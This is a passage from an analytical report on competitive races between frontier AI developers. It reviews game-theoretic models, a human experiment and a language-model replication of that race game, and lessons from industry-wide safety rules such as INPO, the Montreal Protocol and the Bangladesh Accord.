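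When the risk is between 33 and about 78 per cent, both developers would do better if both were safe, but each is still tempted to be unsafe and take the whole prize. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer earns 25 on average, and an unsafe one earns 112.5 reduced in proportion to the risk, so being unsafe earns more until the risk reaches about 78 per cent. Penalties are useful in this range, and above it developers are safe without them. But the risk in this model falls only on the unsafe developer. If it also fell on the public, penalties would be useful at lower levels of risk too.

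### Three laboratories

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the pressure to race. Three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish when they have AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A disaster at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning.

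Gan takes several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrative. In the model, racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of disaster. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of disaster.

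Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. The table below applies the paper's payoff formula to laboratories that must choose between these two speeds and do not adjust to one another. A payoff of 1 is what a laboratory would be worth today if it were sure to survive but could not win the prize.

| | Payoff to a careful laboratory | Payoff to a racing laboratory | Chance of disaster |
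|---|---|---|---|
| **All three careful** | 1.6 | – | 6% |
| **Two careful, one racing** | 0.5 | 2.2 | 39% |
| **One careful, two racing** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 61% |
| **All three racing** | – | 0.5 | 75% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with three players. A laboratory that slows down alone cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to 61 per cent, which benefits everyone considerably. But its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred, and it ends up worse off than if it had raced.

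Gan also models how rivals respond. When one of the three laboratories slows down a little, the other two slow down too if the prize is more than three times what a laboratory would be worth without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. When the first laboratory slows down a lot, the others also slow down, but by less.

Most of the pressure comes from the prize. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger to be acceptable. Under the common rule, a 0.25 per cent reduction in the cumulative hazard is enough, which just offsets the laboratories' impatience. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 per cent. Of this, 0.25 percentage points again offset impatience, 0.5 arise because the laboratory bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. The last figure is partly an assumption, because Gan supposed that racing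 laboratories use half of their computing power for research and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition must be to explain such a race, but not whether it is that strong.

More competitors also make the race shorter and more dangerous. With two laboratories, it lasts almost 28 months and carries a 53 per cent chance of disaster. With four, it lasts less than 15 months and the chance rises to 81 per cent. Forcing every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers the chance of disaster only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the laboratories use the extra safety to race faster.

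One remedy in the model is for every laboratory to publish its findings about capabilities immediately. None could then get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule without a speed limit. Gan admits that real publication comes late, leaves some research private and also reaches foreign rivals.

### Stopping when a rival can see it

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard if both men meant it.

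In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop AI until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. Only the more advanced firm's progress creates danger, and the danger ends when development does. Suppose that, once its rival had stopped, a firm could raise its profits by 2 per cent with another month of work, but at a 3 per cent risk of a disaster that ended all profits. The firm would rather stop too. Its rival can work this out, so the rival can stop first and expect the firm to follow. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once what the other does, both will have stopped by the time the risk of another month outweighs the profit, without any fine or contract.

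The result depends on how quickly each firm learns that its rival has stopped and how much the firms trust each other. If a firm learns only after a long delay, both may go on racing until disaster is certain. The same happens if each thinks the other is probably a fanatic who will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and at high levels two rational firms will almost certainly stop.

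Faster detection does not always help, because it also lets a firm wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both firms wait, neither stops. A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore make an early stop harder to sustain, and only a larger improvement makes it easier again.

### Pacing along a safety threshold

Real pauses can end, as Anthropic's will. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capabilities are at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any time.

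The outcome depends on how the risk compares with the profit from going faster. Suppose a firm's profits grow by 20 per cent a year when it develops at top speed, its rival's progress at that speed reduces them by 10 per cent a year, and safety research advances at half of top speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 5 per cent if both keep to the pace of safety research, so racing together is worth an extra 5 percentage points a year to each. If its rival races regardless, a firm gains 10 points a year by racing too instead of keeping to the safe pace.

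| Yearly risk of disaster above the safe level | Outcome when firms start level with each other and with safety |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing is stable, and lasting restraint is not |
| Between 5% and 10% | Both racing and restraint are stable |
| Above 10% | Restraint is stable, and racing regardless of the rival is not |

The table assumes that the risk stays constant above the safe level and that firms respond only to the present state of the race. In the first row, each firm prefers a joint race to joint restraint, so it would not slow down even if its rival's promise to do so were perfectly reliable. If firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing is the only outcome even when they can make threats that depend on the whole history of the race.

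In the middle row, as in the assurance game, both firms prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one example, a leading firm loses only about 1.5 per cent of its expected payoff if it slows down for a while against a rival that always races. That loss is far smaller than the ruin of Weber's manufacturer, but it is enough to make the firm race. In the last row, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival never does.

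The firms must also begin showing restraint early. When they are tied and only slightly above the safe level, both stop and wait for safety research to catch up. When they are far above it, they keep racing, because their existing models would remain dangerous during a pause and they would lose too much growth by waiting. A firm that plans to be careful later may therefore find that care is no longer in its interest.

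The careful firm in this model may also have to give up its lead. When one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader may slow or stop to let it. If both then keep to the safe pace, the leader benefits from having waited. A lagging firm's racing is therefore not proof that restraint has failed, although a real leader would find it hard to tell whether a rival meant to catch up or overtake.

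Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Firms often have more capable models in their laboratories than they have released. If the safe pace is half of top speed, a firm that secretly works at top speed for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the longest delay in detection at which restraint remains stable, though restraint can hold at any delay if the danger is great enough. They suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as those Anthropic has promised to admit, could shorten the delay. This would work only if the evaluators are allowed to tell rivals what they see.

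### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether two states might each want a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition. In their model, each state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe, which slows it down. They measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory.

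The formulas give two thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to win. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each will pause as long as the other does. A state will pause while its rival races only if the catastrophe is more than 8.9 times as bad. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is less sure racing would bring victory has less reason to take the risk.

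A state with a large lead will pause alone at a much lower threshold of harm. If it would win 88 per cent of the time when both states race, it pauses once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The laggard keeps racing until a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad, because the leader's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Between these values, the leader's restraint is stable and the laggard exploits it, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 15 per cent to about 6.

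In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the players race however large the shared catastrophe is. If a player's rival will go ahead anyway and is just as likely to cause a disaster, the player faces the same danger whether or not it races, so only the prize affects its decision. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, it wins safely. Fear of a disaster can therefore restrain a developer only if its own restraint would make a disaster less likely.

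The model is more favourable to a moratorium than the paper's title suggests, because when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win, safely and with the full benefit of superintelligence. An indefinite ban would offer much less. The paper argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, but it relies mainly on polls, open letters and the founding of safety institutes since 2023. This evidence shows that many people worry about AI, but not how Washington or Beijing would weigh a catastrophe against supremacy. The paper also notes that the states in its model decide only once, and that real governments must deal with domestic politics as well.

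### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play such a race. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company with one competitor. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which advanced them by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which advanced them by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

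The winner, but not the loser, also risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Here is a race that ends after five rounds, in which B goes faster first and A responds.

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A's progress | B's progress | A earns | B earns |
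|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

B wins by half a step, so A would have shared the prize if its last Safe choice had been Unsafe. B's earnings of 8.4 units plus the prize come to 108.4 units. But B chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds and the maximum risk is 60 per cent, so it has a 36 per cent chance of losing everything. A keeps its 6.6 units, about 13 pence, whatever happens.

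The researchers had registered in advance their prediction that participants would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. But participants chose Unsafe at nearly the same rate in both cases, 56.4 per cent of the time at the higher maximum and 55.8 per cent at the lower. Their appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

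The payoffs help to explain the first of these results. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always Safe get 59 units each. If one player is Unsafe once and the other does not respond, the Unsafe player wins and can expect about 103 units when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, and 99 when it is 90 per cent. The higher maximum makes little difference because that player needs only half a step to win.

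In a third group, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, people chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time. At that level, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, with about 61 units each. The researchers added this group later, and about 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The level of risk may therefore not explain all of the difference in behaviour between the two groups.

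The rival's last move mattered most. If the rival had been Unsafe in the previous round, a player's odds of being Unsafe roughly doubled. This fits models in which firms respond to one another's conduct and suggests why lone restraint is fragile, since few people want to stay Safe while a rival pulls ahead. However, the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they warn against reading it as proof of causation.

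The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had been Safe in the previous round, those further behind were more likely to turn Unsafe. In one version of the analysis, an effect at least this strong would arise by chance 4.8 per cent of the time if position made no difference, just under the usual limit of 5 per cent. In another version, the figure is 11.3 per cent. Among players who had themselves just been Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those further ahead more likely to be Unsafe again. The experiment gives only modest support for the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, though the idea may well be true.

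### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported how language models play this game. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

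GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but it does not play like a human. People mainly followed their opponent's last move, while no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. Claude Sonnet 5 also mainly followed its opponent's last move, GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap in progress, and two of the Gemini models responded most to the level of risk. Individual people differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did.

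The effect of falling behind depended on the instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When the researchers told it that its company's executive liked taking risks, the order reversed, to 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last.

Some models probably also don't understand the race. In a test on the rules, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time, but could update the state of the race in only 22 per cent of cases and calculate an expected payoff in 17 per cent. A model like that may choose Safe because of the word's positive associations. Anyone testing an AI safety rule on simulated companies should therefore first check that the models playing the executives can follow the game.

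### What the games leave out

The volunteers in the experiment risked a couple of pounds in about twenty minutes, and had no shareholders, staff or regulators to answer to. A careless winner could lose only its own earnings, so nobody could free-ride on a rival's caution or suffer from its carelessness, as firms and the public might with AI. The experiment is therefore some evidence about rivalry, but little evidence about how people behave when one player can ruin everybody.

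The formal models include a shared disaster, but they treat each company as one decision-maker with a fixed aim. Real companies can lose researchers who think they are moving too fast, or investors who think they are moving too slowly. In Gan's model, laboratories earn nothing from customers until the race ends, so a reputation for caution cannot help them before then. This assumption makes restraint by one company look harder than it may be. The two models by Fudenberg and Koh have the opposite bias because they include only two firms, and trust and monitoring are simpler between two firms than among five.

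The models also assume that firms know how dangerous the next step is, but Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests showed that developers do not. The outcomes in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* depend on a yearly risk that nobody has measured. Two chief executives could read the same test results and disagree about whether that risk is 2 per cent or 12. The one who believed it was 2 per cent would race even against a completely trusted rival, while the other would have reason to slow down.

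## Industry-wide rules in other fields that held or failed

Companies and governments have often tried to bind competitors to a common standard, and researchers have measured the results in a few cases. Five of these attempts covered American chemical plants, American nuclear reactors, the gases that destroy the ozone layer, garment factories in Bangladesh and lending by large banks. They differed in who had to follow the rule, how breaches could be detected, the consequences of a breach and whether members could leave. Two did little to achieve their main purpose. The other three seem to have worked, although each success has at least one other possible explanation.

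### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30 per cent in 1980. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described this approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

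King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members. They followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register in which factories must report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated normal emissions for each plant's size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far it was above or below that level.

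Dirtier companies were more likely to join. After the programme began, non-members increased their yearly rate of improvement by about 11 percentage points, and members by less than 2. In a stricter test that allowed for lasting differences between companies, members still improved more slowly than others in their branch, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that membership slowed it.

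Companies chose whether to join the programme, which could have distorted the comparison. If those that found it hardest to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a study Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013, addressed this by looking at each company's other plants. For example, pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, but would not by itself clean up Dow's plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants, the paper found no average reduction in pollution per employee among members. In some of its calculations, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to similar plants.

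The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), reached a much more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Companies had their own reasons to follow the programme's advice on explosions, because an explosion stops production and puts a company's name in the newspapers, while steady, legal emissions do neither.

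Responsible Care also protected the industry's share prices. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company lowered the share prices of others in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3 per cent within five days. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 per cent, and afterwards it was negligible. Their shared reputation gave chemical companies a strong reason to act together, but they could repair it with plant tours, advertising and prompt explanations, without cutting emissions any faster. Non-members' shares were as well protected as members', so a company could benefit without joining.

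From 2005, members had to have an independent body certify that they followed the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. One possible reason is that a plant can pass certification by having all the required procedures in place, yet pollute as much as before. King is more optimistic. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), he reports that participants have become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic chemicals.

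Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the chemical industry fell by nearly half over the decade that King and Lenox studied. Apart from Responsible Care, the most likely cause is the public emissions register, which let neighbours, journalists and investors see what every plant emitted, whether or not its owner had joined the programme.

### Nuclear power's own inspectors

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nine months later, the American companies that ran reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes a surprising success. It quotes the institute's founding chairman, who said each company was now "a hostage of each other licensee" because an accident at any plant would affect them all.

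The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites, which had 26 owners, every two years. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other companies, spent two weeks at each plant and graded it from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president revealed the grades to the 26 chief executives at a private meeting, where any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it. A 5, which INPO had last given in the late 1980s, meant a shutdown.

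GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, pointed out that INPO had no legal authority over these companies. Its power came from the industry's mutual insurer and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The insurer charged more for plants that INPO graded badly. No company ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover. INPO also told the NRC about serious problems. From 1984 INPO's inspectors complained about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown, INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs.

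This arrangement kept much safety information from the public. INPO's reports were confidential, and GAO found about 12 cases in two years where the NRC issued no notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry.

The oil spill commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became much less frequent, and that collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. It is hard to establish how much INPO contributed, because every company joined and nobody can compare members with non-members, as researchers did for the chemical industry. The NRC's tighter requirements after Three Mile Island and operators' growing experience could also explain some of the improvement.

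Changes in ownership may also have made reactors safer. About half of America's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent producers, mostly around the turn of the century. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after these sales. In a post for LSE (2014), she suggests that the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown because they earned nothing while a reactor stood idle. Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected several problems in such studies and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The sales also came too late to explain the improvements of the 1980s.

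Even if the effect was small, Hausman's mechanism suggests that competition may raise safety standards when the careless firm itself pays for the accident, whereas Homann and Briefs expect competition to lower them. Before the sales, most nuclear companies hardly competed. Regulators set their prices, so the companies could usually recover the cost of extra safety from customers and could not take a rival's market by skimping on it. INPO shows that companies can inspect each other strictly when an insurer and a regulator support them, but it is weak evidence that they would do so during a race.

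Offshore oil companies did compete, and the same body lobbied for them and wrote many of their safety standards. Industry representatives told the oil spill commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which is close to what Briefs meant by marginal morality. The US government then adopted many of the standards as regulations. Between 2004 and 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Differences in weather or type of drilling may explain part of the gap, but the comparison is still some of the best evidence for the order ethicists' view that a firm's conduct depends on the rules around it.

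### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists proposed in 1974 that these gases might destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. According to the OECD, the United States banned CFCs from non-essential sprays in 1978, and British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. It required its parties to cut, and later end, their production and consumption of CFCs.

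Members also had to restrict trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty, unless an outsider could show that it was making the same cuts. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the restrictions were meant to stop companies from moving their factories to countries that had not signed. They also gave those countries a reason to sign, and the negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

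Because the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members, the incentive to join grows with the number of members. Suppose a country would lose 3 points by giving up CFCs, while staying out would lose it a tenth of a point in trade for each member. It would stay out if there were 20 members, since it would lose only 2 points, but join if there were 40, since staying out would then lose it 4. A trade restriction can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, though the first members still need a reason to join. The Protocol helped them by taking effect only once at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country had to begin alone.

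Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty, and the parties have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances it controls. This is by far the clearest success of the five, but trade restrictions may not have been the main cause. Rich countries also used a Multilateral Fund, agreed in 1990, to pay poorer ones to change over. China and India joined within the next two years. Nobody can say with confidence how much the money and the threat of trade restrictions each contributed.

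The treaty also required a fairly small sacrifice. Substitutes became available, and CFC manufacturers could sell those instead. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the agreed cuts would cost the country $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at $3,575 billion if other countries cut too and $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone. On these figures the cuts were worth making whatever other countries did, so the American government was not in a prisoner's dilemma. If only one American manufacturer had stopped making CFCs, it could still have lost business to its competitors, so companies needed a common rule more than their government needed a treaty.

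Countries report their own production, but scientists can check those reports by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. A year later, measurements from South Korea and Japan traced around half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. EIA (2025), an environmental group that investigates illegal trade, notes that the parties' own reviews afterwards found a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions. Even so, scientists detected the cheating within a few years, and they did not need anyone's permission to monitor the air.

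### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western brands did not own the factories inside, and each could save money by ordering from the cheapest factory. Three weeks later two global unions met with the brands, which led to a legally binding agreement called the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. According to IndustriALL, one of the two unions, 43 brands from 13 countries had signed it when it came into force that May. Devex puts the eventual number of signatories at 220.

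The Accord had penalties for both factories and brands. Independent inspectors examined the factories, and workers could complain to an independent body without risking their jobs. A factory that refused to make repairs lost its contracts with every brand in the Accord. This had happened to 109 factories by the fifth anniversary of the disaster. A brand that failed to meet its own obligations could face arbitration. The unions brought two such cases, and one of the brands settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million. A signatory could decline to renew the agreement when it expired, but could not resign earlier if repairs became expensive.

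Factories under the Accord and a parallel American scheme became safer, though researchers disagree about the drawbacks. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey to compare garment workers with workers in other manufacturing industries before and after the collapse. Sick leave and some measures of safety improved. But fewer workers had written contracts, and women's average hourly wages had fallen significantly a few years later.

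*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that Bangladesh had 33.3 per cent fewer garment factories by 2016, and 28.3 per cent fewer garment workers by 2017, than it would have had without the disaster and the reaction to it. The method, synthetic control, combines data from other places to estimate what would have happened in Bangladesh otherwise, so the result depends heavily on how closely the combined data match Bangladesh. Neither study isolates the Accord's effect, because the government also raised the minimum wage at the time and brands became more reluctant to use small subcontractors.

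Those other changes also make it harder to tell how much the contract improved safety. Rana Plaza had embarrassed every company that bought clothes in Bangladesh, and some repairs would have followed without any contract. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up their own scheme without the unions. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* credits both schemes with better conditions in many factories. If the two did about equally well, the unions' enforceable contract may have mattered less than large buyers' willingness to inspect their suppliers and drop those that refused repairs. The contract's advantage would show later, when public attention had faded. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* records that the Accord is still in force, in a version that took effect on 1 November 2023 and now also covers Pakistan.

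### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

A bank that refuses to lend to an oil company may just send the business to another bank. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded under the United Nations in 2021, tried to solve this by having banks jointly promise to align their lending with net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025) reports that the alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, with more than 40 per cent of the world's banking assets. Members set and published their own targets and could leave whenever they wanted.

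After Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024, American banks began to leave the UN-backed net-zero banking alliance, followed by Canadian banks and others. Profit's *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law. On 27 August 2025 the alliance asked its remaining members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance, and on 3 October it announced that it was closing immediately. A similar group for asset managers had suspended its activities earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025).

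Political pressure explains the timing better than competition does. Banks in every country had a reason to cheat from the beginning, but they started leaving when the American government turned against the alliance's goal, and the American banks left first. The order of departures doesn't prove this, because American and Canadian banks also do a lot of business with oil and gas companies. Either way, the alliance couldn't keep its members under pressure because they could leave without penalty.

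The alliance may not have restrained the banks much while it lasted. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez used European credit records to study banks with net-zero commitments. These banks did not cut lending to the industries they had promised to help decarbonise or lend more to renewable energy projects, and their borrowers were no more likely than others to reduce emissions. If the same is true of American banks, leaving the alliance changed little beyond their public label.

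### Coverage, detection, sanction and exit

| | Whom the rule bound | How others could find a breach | Cost of breaking the rule or leaving | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible Care** | Owners of about a third of US chemical plants | Self-assessment, with outside certification from 2005 | Almost none in practice | No faster fall in emissions, probably fewer accidents |
| **INPO** | Every US nuclear operator | Inspection by peers every two years | Costlier insurance or none, action by the regulator | Fewer emergency shutdowns, but no comparison group |
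| **Montreal Protocol** | Eventually every country | National reports and measurements of the air | Restricted trade for outsiders | Nearly complete phase-out |
| **Bangladesh Accord** | About 220 brands and, through them, their suppliers | Independent inspectors and workers' complaints | Arbitration for brands, lost customers for factories | Safer factories, perhaps fewer jobs |
| **Net-Zero Banking Alliance** | Banks with over 40 per cent of world assets | Published targets and reports | None | No sign of changed lending in Europe |

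In the three cases where the rule held, someone other than the member concerned could find a breach, and both cheating and leaving carried a heavy penalty. In the game with two developers, inspection determines the chance of detection, *p*, and the penalty, *F*, comes from the insurer, the trade restriction or the loss of customers. Each time, the penalty came from outside the group of competitors, so none of the three cases shows competitors keeping their word to one another unaided. INPO relied on the NRC, the brands had signed a contract that unions could enforce, and governments controlled trade at their borders.

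Three cases are a small sample, and they are famous partly because they succeeded. Their common features also occurred together, so comparing the cases cannot show which features caused the success. Responsible Care offers a partial test, because it added outside inspection in 2005 without a corresponding penalty. The lack of any clear effect suggests that inspection achieves little on its own.

Participation varied more. The Montreal Protocol needed nearly every country to join, because CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever they are released. The two Bangladeshi schemes reached only about 60 per cent of the country's garment makers and still did much good, because a sound building protects the people inside it even if other factories are unsafe. AI is more like the ozone case if an unsafe system anywhere can endanger everyone.

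### Where AI differs

A reactor changes little in the 24 months between two INPO inspections. A frontier developer that produces two generations of models a year would release four in that time, and the five or six weeks that an INPO inspection takes would be a noticeable part of each generation's life. Chemical companies took five years after Bhopal to adopt Responsible Care, and about fifteen more to require outside certification. The Accord shows that competitors can agree on a binding text within weeks, but the hazards it covered, such as locked fire exits, were already well understood. An AI rule would have to leave the details to inspectors who can revise them quickly, which would give the inspectors more power and companies more reason to lobby them.

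The largest difference between the chemical industry and AI is probably measurement. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American law made factories report their emissions in pounds, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an AI model, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. Regulators can count computing power, completed tests or security staff instead. Responsible Care used similar measures, and its members put the required procedures in place, but their emissions fell no faster than non-members'. King and Lenox add that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen", since it makes careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders. A safety certificate for AI would have the same drawback if every developer could get one.

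Companies also had little to gain by breaking these rules. INPO's 2010 budget of 99 million dollars came to less than a million for each of America's 104 reactors, and a company that refused to pay could not have used the savings to capture the national electricity market. A brand that ignored the Accord could buy slightly cheaper shirts. An insurance surcharge would hardly affect an AI developer that expected to win most of the market by being careless. Losing all its large customers might affect it, so the Accord's penalty is a better model than a fixed fine. But brands could easily switch shirt factories, while a hospital or an army may not want to give up the most capable model.

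INPO, Responsible Care and the Accord each followed an accident that frightened the industry but left it and its potential regulators able to respond. The US Navy was also able to respond after it lost the submarine *Thresher* with 129 people aboard in 1963. It set up a new safety system within 54 days, and the oil spill commission reported that no submarine certified under that system had been lost since. AI developers may not be able to respond in this way if their first serious accident is irreversible. If each serious accident had a one in ten chance of being too large to recover from, an industry that needed one accident before it accepted a strict rule would run a 10 per cent risk of an unrecoverable disaster, and an industry that needed three would run a 27 per cent risk.

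Smaller incidents could provide the warning instead. OpenAI's training delay in September followed one that killed nobody. INPO collects lessons from such events and sends them to all plants without naming the site, which encourages companies to report them. But industries can also get used to near misses. Between 1996 and 2009, companies in the Gulf of Mexico reported 79 accidents in which they lost control of an oil or gas well. For much of that time, their lobby resisted a rule to require a complete safety management system at every company. The government announced such a rule in September 2010, five months after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers.

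## Industry-wide rules for AI so far

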